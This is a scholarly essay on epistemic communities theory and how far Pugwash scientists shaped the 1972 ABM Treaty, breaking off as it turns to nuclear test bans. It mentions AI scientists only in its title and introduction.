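# Epistemic communities, the Pugwash scientists and the influence of Chinese AI scientists

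## What an epistemic community is and when it has influence

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who agree on how a technical problem works and on what governments should do about it. International relations scholars use the term to explain why states sometimes change their view of their own interests. The idea bears on whether scientists who agree across borders can change which dangerous technologies their own countries build. During the Cold War, the best-known attempt to do this for nuclear arms was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 on. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), since prominent Chinese and Western AI scientists began to sign joint statements on AI safety in 2023.

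Scientists seldom control budgets, armies or factories, so their agreement can have an effect only by influencing people who do. Most of the theory concerns how and when that happens.

### Haas's definition

The sociologist Burkart Holzner used the phrase "epistemic community" in 1968 (Cross 2013, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*). Its standard meaning comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), which introduced a special issue of *International Organization* with case studies on subjects from whaling to nuclear arms control. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy in that domain. Its members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but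 they have four things in common. They share values, which give them a reason to act. They share beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would lead to which results. They judge evidence by the same tests of validity. They also share a policy enterprise, directing their professional work at a particular set of problems because they believe this will make people better off.

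The whaling case in the special issue shows how an epistemic community differs from interest groups, professions and government departments. Cetologists, the biologists who study whales, based their advice on what they knew of whale populations, while whaling company managers wanted to protect their business and environmental campaigners were pursuing a cause. If new counts had contradicted the cetologists' model of how whale stocks recover, the cetologists would, by Haas's criterion, have withdrawn from the policy debate. The managers and campaigners would have carried on, because their aims did not depend on the model. Zoologists as a profession share training and methods, but they have no common commitment on how many whales people may kill. Officials in a fisheries ministry might share one, but Haas expects government departments to work largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

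Few scholars check for all four elements of the definition when they identify a community, partly because it is hard to find out what experts privately value. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's article and concluded that most of them use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

The definition also does not require the experts to be right, so a community can be influential and mistaken. Haas treats knowledge as belief that a community has accepted by its own tests, and he wants to explain the political effect of such beliefs.

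### From uncertainty to policy

The causal account has three steps, which Haas calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It begins when leaders face a problem they do not understand well enough to tell what their interest requires. This tends to happen when success depends heavily on what other states choose, or when an action has many consequences that can be estimated only in part. Leaders then need an account of some physical or social process, how it connects with other processes, and what would probably follow from each course of action, rather than raw data or a guess at a rival's intentions. One of Haas's examples is the problem of how to avert nuclear war.

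Experts supply that account based on their shared beliefs, which is why Haas speaks of interpretation. They may tell a government outright what its interest is, or describe the problem in a way that leads officials to that conclusion. Leaders still make the choice, but much of the experts' influence comes from narrowing the options by explaining why some cannot work.

In the third step, members of the community take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Policy can then outlast the alarm that prompted it, and it can spread because officials persuaded by the experts in one country press other governments.

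Learning of this kind leads states to cooperate only if the expert consensus gives them a reason to. Haas notes that the new consensus among experts on international commodity arrangements was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts at coordination collapsed.

Leaders do not always notice how little they understand. Ministries follow their usual routines out of habit, and according to Haas, they often look for help only after a crisis or shock. Experts can cause the shock themselves when a finding reaches the news and alarms the public and politicians at the same time.

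Haas reports that the contributors to the special issue disagree about what leaders then do with the advice. Some draw on organisation theory and presume that leaders will seek information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Others draw on the study of politics and presume that leaders will defer only to advice that serves ends they already have or helps them widen a coalition. Haas leaves room for both views. A crisis may leave leaders unsure even of their own political interest, and experts called in for political reasons may end up steering policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. But he also notes that leaders may use experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to excuse a delay, or to take the blame if things go wrong. The earlier research he cites, on American science policy and regulation, also gives little support to the idea that leaders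 defer to experts, since it found that scientists had at best a slight and passing influence.

The two accounts look much alike from the outside, because in both a leader consults scientists and then does what they advised. They differ over what the leader would have done without the advice. If leaders defer to scientists, scientists can persuade a government that wants a weapon not to build one, whereas if leaders only use advice, scientists can at most help a government that already wants to stop.

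The standard account of timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon distinguished problems that have caught officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political events such as elections or swings in the national mood. These develop largely independently, but now and then they come together because a problem has become pressing or a new administration is looking for something to do. Advocates then have a limited time, which Kingdon called a policy window, to attach their proposal to the problem or political event. The window closes when attention moves on, the people in office change, or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Advocates who start working out a proposal only once the window is open are usually too late.

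Cross doubts that crises matter as much as Haas supposed. She argues that uncertainty is close to a permanent state in world politics, and that even if leaders consult experts more often after a crisis, the experts do not necessarily succeed more often. She also argues that a group may need to have earned a hearing before the crisis, which fits well with Kingdon.

### Six conditions for influence

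Five of the six conditions under which experts are likely to change policy come from Haas, Kingdon and the scholars who followed them, and the sixth is an addition to their work.

1. *Independent agreement.* The experts share a diagnosis and hold it on their own judgement, not on instruction. The shared diagnosis comes from Haas's definition. The stress on independence answers an objection by Ronald Krebs, which Cross reports: experts may simply reflect the culture and strategic interest of their own country.

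2. *Leaders' uncertainty.* Decision-makers do not know what their interest requires and look for advice. This is the first step in Haas's account, and Cross, reviewing two decades of later work, found that it still stood out among the conditions that scholars propose.

3. *State access.* The experts can reach the people who decide, directly or through one trusted intermediary. Cross credits the point to Haas and to William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who studied how experts brought services into world trade talks. Their version is stricter and asks for access to all the necessary top decision-makers. The looser wording allows for differences in domestic structure, the way power is arranged between a state and its society, since in a very centralised state one well-placed patron may be enough.

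4. *Technical monopoly.* Leaders cannot get knowledge of equal quality from anyone else, such as the military or companies. Haas treats control over knowledge as a form of power, and a second supplier weakens that control. Cross adds a related finding by John Peterson, that experts persuade more easily when the networks they compete with are less cohesive or less certain of their aims. South Africa's AIDS policy is an example of the opposite situation. There, as Dunlop recounts from work by Jeremy Youde, a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different understanding of the disease and radically different prescriptions.

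5. *Policy window.* There is a limited time in which leaders already have other reasons to act on the matter. This is Kingdon's idea. Peter Hall's argument that experts persuade more readily when decision-makers are unhappy with past policies, which Cross includes in her review, points the same way.

6. *Authority over the builders.* A decision by the persuaded leaders binds those who build the technology. None of these authors makes this a condition, and for their security cases they hardly needed to. Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, the security case in the 1992 issue, concerned weapons that governments ordered, paid for and owned. A leader who had changed his mind could stop the orders. Where companies build a technology for their own customers, the leader also needs a law or some other hold over the companies, and has to be willing to use it. Haas's own case in the issue,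 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes closer to that situation.

Nobody has shown that all of these conditions are necessary. The findings that Cross collects take the form "more likely to be persuasive when", so the conditions are best read as raising the odds of influence. They can also conflict. Experts who work inside a government have access almost by definition, but the closer they are to its leaders, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether they are giving their own judgement or following instructions.

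### Objections and replies

Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, objected that analysts of cooperation often treat power and knowledge as competing, or at least separable, explanations, although the two are bound together in negotiation. He saw an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who want to get their policy adopted rather than gain materially. To grow into a winning coalition, they have to bargain like everyone else, but the scholars who developed the epistemic communities approach had worked out practically no theory of bargaining.

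In a hypothetical case, two countries share a polluted lake. A clean-up would cost 25 million dollars, but each country values a clean lake at only 10 million, so no division of the cost suits both. Biologists then convince the two governments that the pollution will destroy the fishery, and each now values the clean-up at 15 million. Both would accept any split in which neither pays more than 15 million, so the biologists have created what negotiators call a zone of possible agreement. Whether a country pays 10 million or 15 million depends on its patience, allies and alternatives rather than on the biology.

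The theory's defenders conceded much of this. Haas had already accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly affects what expert networks achieve. In *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Adler and Haas (1992) accepted that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. They still maintain that experts help form the interests over which states later bargain, and Sebenius agrees that the approach is useful for its emphasis on perceptions and learning. Dunlop reads the dispute as suggesting that experts may need more politically astute allies before their knowledge has its full effect. The more modest claim that expertise can make an agreement possible without deciding its terms is defensible.

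One of the special issue's own case studies raised a different difficulty. *A World Economy Restored* (Ikenberry, 1992) examined the British and American economists behind the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement, the blueprint for the post-war monetary order. The US State Department wanted free trade, while the British wartime cabinet wanted to secure full employment and was considering keeping its preferential trade within the empire. Trade talks deadlocked, and Treasury officials from the two countries then shifted the negotiations to monetary questions. There, ideas inspired by the economist John Maynard Keynes offered a compromise, an open system of trade and payments that still let governments pursue full employment at home.

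Ikenberry denies that the economists fully formed an epistemic community. Policymakers such as Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, had brought them into government, and they became a community only during the negotiations. They shared a professional outlook but not a set of scientific causal claims. Above all, leaders listened to them because their ideas suited the political needs of the moment and made new coalitions possible. Haas calls the study a limiting case, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political disputes.

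Ikenberry argues that American power can explain why the post-war economy was open rather than closed, but that several kinds of open order would have served American interests, and the economists helped determine which one the two governments chose. He calls the war a "breakpoint" at which governments had to write new rules, and many leaders were dissatisfied with the old ones. In the terms used above, the economists had excellent access and a wide policy window, but they lacked independence at the start.

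Cross thinks that who assembles the experts has little effect on how they behave. A committee convened by officials can come to act independently of them, and members inside government have better access than outsiders. Dunlop gives origins more weight, because decision-makers sometimes select experts to justify a decision they have already made. Such experts can still affect how a goal is pursued, but they have little say over the goal itself. Each account fits some real committees. A committee's formal charter does not show which account fits it, so it is more informative to check whether the committee has ever reached a conclusion that its sponsors did not want.

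Cross complains that after 1992 most scholars studied one group, usually of scientists, in one case, which makes it hard to say why some communities succeed where others fail. The choice of cases has also favoured the theory. Dunlop points out that Haas's founding studies show the most that experts can achieve, and Anthony Zito, a sceptic, deliberately picked the European Union's acid rain policy as an easy test. Even there, he found that the Union's fragmented decision-making gave opponents many chances to block an idea.

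Cross proposes comparing epistemic communities by their internal cohesion, because she expects a cohesive group to be more persuasive than a divided one. She would measure cohesion by the members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. She gives particular weight to small informal meetings, because people form ties there that survive disagreement on substance. One of her examples is the senior military officers who represent their countries in the European Union. When their governments send firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, these officers often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

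Cross herself says this is a hypothesis for now, and there is some evidence of its limits. Dunlop cites a 2007 survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union. The scientists' policy preferences varied with their place on the left-right spectrum and their national context. Shared training in physics evidently does not remove political differences, which is a reason to check whether scientists from two countries who sign the same text agree independently, rather than assuming that they do.

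### How scholars infer influence

Researchers cannot observe influence directly. A government that signs a treaty scientists recommended might have signed it anyway. Haas describes the method for establishing influence as straightforward but painstaking. The researcher first identifies the community's members and their beliefs from early publications, testimony before legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. Members' names tend to recur on delegation lists and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. The researcher then follows their activities up to the decision to find out who told whom what, and when. Political scientists call this process tracing. The order of events matters because if a minister was already making an argument before the scientists brought it to him, they were not its source.

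The next step is to ask what would have happened without the experts. Ikenberry says his own argument would fail if British and American leaders already had well-developed plans for the post-war economy and merely called in like-minded economists to refine them, or if the leaders would have reached roughly the same settlement without the economists. History cannot be rerun, so he recommends comparing the case with a similar one, the attempted settlement after the First World War, which ended in disorder. Haas also recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the years before, during and after its activity.

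Such comparisons never remove all doubt, but they separate strong claims of influence from weak ones. A claim is strongest when leaders held a clear position, heard a new argument from identifiable people, and then changed course even though this put them at some disadvantage. If leaders had wanted the outcome all along, the experts may still have contributed, for instance to the wording of a treaty, but they contributed less.

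### Pugwash and unofficial diplomacy

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists, issued in July 1955. The year before, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The signatories warned that such weapons put the future of the human race in doubt, and they urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met for this purpose in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes informal meetings to which the organisers invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of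 their governments. The sessions were private, so participants could explore positions that their governments had not taken. The founders aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open among scientists, and educate the public.

Such meetings are now called Track II diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between people from rival states who have no mandate to negotiate. If officials also take part, the usual term is Track 1.5. Track II describes a type of meeting, and the people who attend may or may not form an epistemic community. Kraft and colleagues class Pugwash among the "transnational advocacy networks", which combined scientific expertise with campaigning for arms control and disarmament. Some participants probably met all four of Haas's criteria, while others shared little more than a fear of nuclear war.

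Process tracing is difficult here because, as Kraft and colleagues observe, many of the relevant records remain classified, and the informality that made the meetings useful also makes their results hard to assess. They borrow from James Voorhees a distinction between direct influence on a state's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. As evidence that it mattered, they mention acknowledgements by Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash shared in 1995 with Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving secretary general. Those tributes show that powerful people valued the conferences, but finding out what any of them would have decided without the scientists requires looking at particular weapons and treaties.

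## Pugwash scientists and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences

Scholars trace the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 back to Pugwash more often than any other agreement. In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up trying to defend their whole territories against each other's nuclear missiles. According to *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* by the former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin (2021), the Soviet Union in 1964 considered defence moral and offence immoral, and was already building a missile defence system around Moscow. Eight years later the Communist Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted strict limits on such systems. In between, American scientists had tried to convince Soviet colleagues, some of whom had connections to the Soviet leadership, that missile defences were dangerous.

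### Why a shield could make war more likely

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming warhead before it lands. Several of the Americans who argued against such missiles had worked on them for the US government. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Jack Ruina had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They doubted that interceptors could stop a determined attacker, who could add warheads and decoys. They also thought the attempt would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. This second objection is now called the strategic stability argument.

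The argument for limiting missile defences begins with deterrence: neither country attacks, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to devastate the attacker in return. In an invented example, each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim would fire back the remaining 100. Without missile defences, all 100 would arrive, and that prospect is enough to deter the attack.

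If each country also has 80 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead, only 20 of the 100 retaliating warheads arrive. The same interceptors barely weaken a full first strike of 1,000 warheads, since 920 get through. Defences therefore help the country that attacks first much more than the country that waits. In a crisis where both governments fear an attack, this gives each a stronger reason to attack first.

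Missile defences drive an arms race because the other side builds more warheads to offset them. If one side's interceptors can stop 80 warheads, the other needs 180 to survive a first strike for 100 to get through. If only one in ten survives, it must own 1,800, which is 800 more than it would need without the interceptors. Cautious planners also have to assume that the rival's interceptors work. If the interceptors in fact stop only 20 warheads, 160 get through, and the country that built them is worse protected than it was without any.

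| Invented case | Warheads owned | Survive a first strike | Intercepted | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 working interceptors | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Rival builds up in response | 1,800 | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Same build-up, poor interceptors | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 160 |

The example assumes that the share of surviving warheads stays the same as arsenals grow, and that both governments want only to deter. The second assumption did not fit the Soviet Union of the early 1960s well, because its military planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. Soviet generals therefore had little reason to object to missile defences, which reward striking first. As Soviet strategy moved towards deterrence by retaliation over the decade, the American argument became easier to accept.

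Wiesner also made an exception for a world in which both countries had abolished their offensive missiles. Defences might then be reassuring, because they could stop the few missiles that one side had secretly kept. But he thought defences would be extremely unsettling if each side kept a small deterrent, which he had once put at 100 to 200 rockets.

### The meetings of 1964 to 1967

The Soviet delegation heard the case against missile defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a mechanical engineer and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation and was deeply sceptical. He later recalled that the Soviet side had not even thought Ruina's 1964 proposal to ban defences worth analysing. They assumed that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons, and they could not have defended the idea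 to a public that remembered the destruction of the Second World War. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the Soviet participants also did not at first accept the logic of deterrence, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

Much of that work took place outside the main conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Two earlier chairmen had tried to organise it from 1961. The Ford Foundation gave it money in 1963, and Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy. According to the American Academy's archive guide *RG XXI-B*, the first joint session ran for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. It was off the record, and missile defence was one of its main subjects. A session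 in Moscow followed in 1965.

By late 1964 Millionshchikov had become more sympathetic to the American case. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), draws on two American scientists who met him before and after the change and attributed it to the informal meetings in between. Accounts of his views vary, and the two scientists were not neutral witnesses, since they had tried to persuade him. Still, this is better evidence than historians usually have for a change of mind in a closed society, and it concerns the head of the delegation.

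American officials were making the same case, with less apparent success. When Premier Alexei Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused", and he continued to defend such systems in public. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences, and a military member of the same delegation disagreed. In the early years of Pugwash, the Soviet government had tried to dictate what its delegates said, with mixed success. Its control had weakened by the time the delegates took up missile defence, but it still monitored them, and the disagreement caught the attention of the Soviet political leadership.

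At the end of December 1967, Doty's group went to Moscow for three days of talks. The American side included Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Officials from the State Department and the US arms control agency had briefed them three weeks earlier. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government into official talks. Doty told the Soviet scientists that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, though its members spoke for themselves. Soviet observers, some of them officials, sat at the back and took no part.

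The American minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, record the argument in unusual detail. Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet that could move forward but not back. A Soviet participant asked whether missile defences had really led the Americans to put several warheads on one missile. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, answered that they had, and said that this might be an overreaction but it was happening. Wiesner said that, as an engineer, he would much rather work on confusing the other side's defences than on building effective ones.

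The minutes also complicate the story of Soviet conversion, because they record Millionshchikov saying that the Americans had shifted. In 1964, he said, they had wanted to ban defences alone, but now they were willing to discuss offence and defence together, as the Soviet side had always asked. He was very satisfied with the change. Wiesner conceded the point in his discussion paper for the meeting. Millionshchikov may have been speaking partly for the benefit of the silent observers, who would have liked to hear that the other side had given way. But the Americans had changed their proposal, and by accepting the Soviet demand to treat offence and defence together, they made their case easier for a Soviet scientist to support at home.

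Aleksandr Shchukin argued for missile defences more firmly than anyone else in the room. The Americans listed him as an academician from an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad and misspelled his name throughout the minutes. He in fact chaired the scientific and technical council of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production, and was one of the main thinkers behind the missile defence programme. Shchukin repeated that better defences were good at every level of armament. When the Americans proposed defences too thin to upset the balance, he replied that such a system would be a "cobweb" that protected nobody. But he also called the American readiness to discuss both kinds of weapon new and hopeful.

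### How the argument reached the leadership

*On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), an excerpt from memoirs first published in 2007, gives the fullest account from inside the Soviet government. The diplomat Roland Timerbaev worked in the Foreign Ministry under Kirill Novikov, who believed that the Soviet Union could not build an effective nationwide defence and that trying would only provoke the Americans into adding offensive weapons. From early 1964, Moscow received reports of American appeals to give up missile defences. The first appeal seems to have come on 16 January 1964, when William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster estimated that a major system would cost 15 to 20 billion dollars or more. Americans also appealed to a deputy foreign minister and to well-known Soviet scholars who took part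 in Pugwash.

Novikov told Timerbaev to collect these messages. In late 1965 or early 1966, once he had enough, Timerbaev took the matter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko signed a note asking the Politburo, the party's highest body, to have the relevant agencies study the problem and work out a position. Shchukin then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence. Despite this resistance, on 18 March 1966 Moscow instructed Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting missile defences, provided that any deal also covered offensive weapons.

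The Soviet government was therefore exploring limits 21 months before the December 1967 meeting, at which Millionshchikov still thought it too early to take the scientists' questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, he would be questioned like a student in an examination, and he did not yet have the answers. The talks of 1964 and 1965 were early enough to have influenced the first Soviet step, but those of 1967 can only have influenced later ones, such as how strict a limit to accept. In Timerbaev's account, the Pugwash scholars were one of several sources of American appeals, and diplomats took the matter to the Politburo.

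The scientists also had their own access to the Soviet leadership through Mstislav Keldysh, Millionshchikov's superior and the president of the Academy of Sciences, whose leading members Brezhnev and Kosygin respected. Keldysh gave the participants lunch on the last day of the 1967 meeting. He is also known to have argued for a strategy based on deterrence at an important leadership meeting on offensive forces. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist in Doty's group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group would meet in the Presidium of the Academy, its governing body. Evangelista adds that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leadership.

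There is very little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. Evangelista had access to Russian archives, and one of the most useful documents he found there was a September 1972 report by Millionshchikov on fifteen years of Pugwash. Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had every reason to claim credit for a treaty signed four months earlier. The lack of evidence is partly due to secrecy. Soviet leaders left few records of any advice on arms control, so the lack of a memorandum from Millionshchikov to Brezhnev does not show that he never gave his opinion.

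### What the treaty limited

In the summer of 1968 Johnson and Kosygin agreed to open negotiations on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until late 1969. Timerbaev, quoted by Nazarkin, remembers that the Americans then mainly wanted to limit defences, while the Soviet side mainly wanted to limit offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting defences, along with some restrictions on offensive arms. During the talks Soviet negotiators themselves proposed extensive limits on defences.

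The treaty barred each country from building a defence of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Doty had put American strategic forces in 1967 at about 2,200 delivery vehicles, so the permitted defences could not have stopped a serious retaliatory attack. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

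A separate interim agreement restricted offensive missiles, but the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty itself probably had little direct effect on the arms race, because neither government had firm plans for a large missile defence. Its main benefit was political. It came out of the first bilateral arms control negotiations between the two powers, and both publicly accepted that missile defences could be destabilising, which made later talks easier.

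### Three accounts of the scientists' part

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, places the epistemic community inside the United States and describes it as several factions with enough common ground to unite against their rivals. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, and the American government chose their ideas as the basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became the core of the treaty. On this account, the American government's choice was the decisive step, after which its diplomats could carry the theory to Moscow as well as its scientists could.

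The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998) treats the scientists as transnational agents. He calls them icebreakers, who kept talking through the Cold War and the Vietnam War. His sources led him to stress Pugwash's importance as a forum for communication, but also its limitations. Pugwash could have been important in this way even if it never changed a Soviet leader's mind.

Evangelista makes the strongest claim of the three. He argues that transnational networks at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society in which advice had great effect once it reached the top, owing to the country's domestic structure. In the case of missile defence, he thinks the scientists' concern about stability was decisive. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote earlier, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich,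 the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade their government. Von Hippel himself took part in later exchanges of this kind.

Adler and Evangelista agree that the idea came from the Americans and disagree mainly about who passed it on. The Americans already had the idea when they came to the meetings. Strong evidence shows that the meetings built trust and changed the minds of some Soviet participants, but it is less certain that these participants needed the meetings to change their minds. Soviet scientists could follow the American debate in print, and Evangelista found Soviet citizens, including scientists who never attended Pugwash, who had turned against missile defences through their own reading and thinking. However, he considers them unusually independent, and a trusted colleague who could answer objections was more likely to convince a Soviet reader than a printed article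 about American interests.

The evidence is weak for the steps that matter most for policy. The scientists probably pressed the argument on the leaders, but this is undocumented. It is even harder to show that they made the leaders accept a settlement they would otherwise have refused. There is no sign that either government used Pugwash to pass on information about its own missile defence plans.

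### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had lost faith in the technology. If all their advisers thought an effective defence impossible, they would have given up almost nothing by signing a treaty, and could have done so without caring whether defences were destabilising. Novikov's opinion fits this explanation. Timerbaev's account also supports it, but he may have mixed up the timing of events. He writes that the United States already had missiles with multiple warheads that could easily overcome the Moscow system, whereas the Americans at the 1967 meeting said such missiles were still under development. In the passage Nazarkin quotes, Timerbaev also says that the Soviet Union did not want to start with limits on defences partly because it was making progress in missile defence when the talks began.

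Evangelista believes that considerable optimism about the technology survived in Moscow. If so, the leaders needed some other reason to give it up. The surviving evidence does not settle whether they acted on such a reason or simply doubted that the technology would work, and the two possibilities seem about equally likely. They are not entirely separate, because American scientists had argued since 1964 both that interceptors would fail against a determined opponent and that they would feed an arms race. Any pessimism in Moscow may therefore have owed something to Pugwash, though Soviet engineers also had their own test results to learn from.

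Soviet leaders also wanted an agreement for its own sake. Brezhnev and Kosygin hoped for better relations with Washington, and a treaty would show that the United States accepted them as equals. Soviet officials praised the treaty's equality above all else. The U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation*, from the early 1970s, argues that the Americans approached SALT as a problem of scientific analysis while the Soviet side approached it as a political process. Saving money was an older motive. According to the U.S. State Department, American intelligence had concluded in 1964 that Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, wanted to save money on defence. These motives better explain why Moscow wanted an agreement than why it chose this one, since a government that believed in its missile defences could have sought an agreement on something else.

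Even without the Pugwash meetings, Soviet leaders could also have learned the stability argument from American officials, and would still have known what the Americans thought. Foster made his appeal to Dobrynin in the same month as the Udaipur conference, and McNamara made the case to Kosygin in person. But a Soviet leader had good reason to suspect an American defence secretary who urged him to give up his defences. He would have found it easier to trust the same advice from a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, who had tested it in argument and could explain why it served Soviet interests. Soviet officials later used the language of stability themselves, but this does not prove that they believed it, because they may have adopted American terms to show that they were ready to negotiate.

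No single rival explanation accounts for the treaty, but together they could account for it without the scientists. The most defensible conclusion is that the scientists gave leaders who were already inclined towards an agreement a better reason to accept this one. The leaders may have refused without that reason, but this is not proven. This is a moderately strong claim by the standard set out earlier, under which the strongest cases are those where leaders changed course despite some disadvantage to themselves.

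### A case chosen for its success

Scholars return to the ABM Treaty because it is the case in which Pugwash appears to have achieved most. It is therefore useful for studying how scientists can influence a government and how much they might achieve at best, but it cannot show how often meetings like Pugwash's influence policy. Researchers who start from a treaty and look back for scientists who discussed the issue will usually find some, because scientists met throughout the period on every major question of arms control.

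The same scientists failed on other issues. At the December 1967 meeting the chemist Aleksandr Vinogradov reminded his colleagues that governments had not carried out any Pugwash proposal, including the complete test ban and the non-proliferation treaty. The group also spent its whole second day on the Vietnam War. The Soviet scientists urged an American withdrawal, the Americans asked Moscow to help start negotiations, and neither side persuaded the other. The participants, their access and their mutual trust were the same as in the discussion of missile defences, but Vietnam was not a technical question and both governments were already committed to a side in the war.

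The Soviet and American participants were also unusually well connected. Few unofficial dialogues include the vice-president of a national academy whose superiors know the head of government, or a future national security adviser such as Kissinger. This group's results are therefore weak evidence about dialogues between people without such connections.

### The treaty and the six conditions

Five of the six conditions held at least in part. The one that did not was technical monopoly.

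| Condition | Did it hold? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Partly | Wiesner and Ruina had opposed missile defences in their advice to their own government. The Soviet government still monitored its delegates, but its control over them had weakened, and one of them openly contradicted a military colleague in 1967. |
| Leaders' uncertainty | Yes | In 1966 the Foreign Ministry asked the Politburo to have agencies study the problem, and Soviet leaders defended missile defences in public while they explored limits in private. |
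| State access | Yes | Millionshchikov could reach Brezhnev and Kosygin through the Academy. What he told them is largely unknown. |
| Technical monopoly | No | Shchukin and the military gave the leaders competing advice, and American officials supplied the stability argument directly. |
| Policy window | Yes | From 1968 both governments wanted an arms control agreement. |
| Authority over the builders | Yes | Missile defence was a state programme, so a Politburo decision could stop it. |

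If the scientists did change the decision, they did so against Shchukin, an expert with a stronger official position, which would mean that experts can have influence without a technical monopoly. But if the missile defence programme had already lost its credibility with the leadership by 1972, Shchukin was no longer a serious competitor, and the case provides little evidence about whether scientists can prevail over one.

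## Nuclear test bans from Khrushchev to Gorbachev

The Pugwash scientists had less success with nuclear testing than with missile defence. They wanted a complete ban, which governments did not agree on until 1996. American and Soviet scientists worked for one under Nikita Khrushchev, Leonid Brezhnev and Mikhail Gorbachev, using many of the same arguments. Because the leaders changed more than the arguments did, the issue helps show which political conditions the scientists' influence depended on.

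### Why underground tests were the obstacle

A nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water leaves traces that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground. Distant seismometers record the tremor, but in the early 1960s scientists often could not tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would be spies.

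Moscow had not always refused on-site inspections. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets offered three in August 1960, when the Americans were asking for 20. They withdrew the offer in November 1961 and walked out of the Geneva talks two months later, after 353 meetings.

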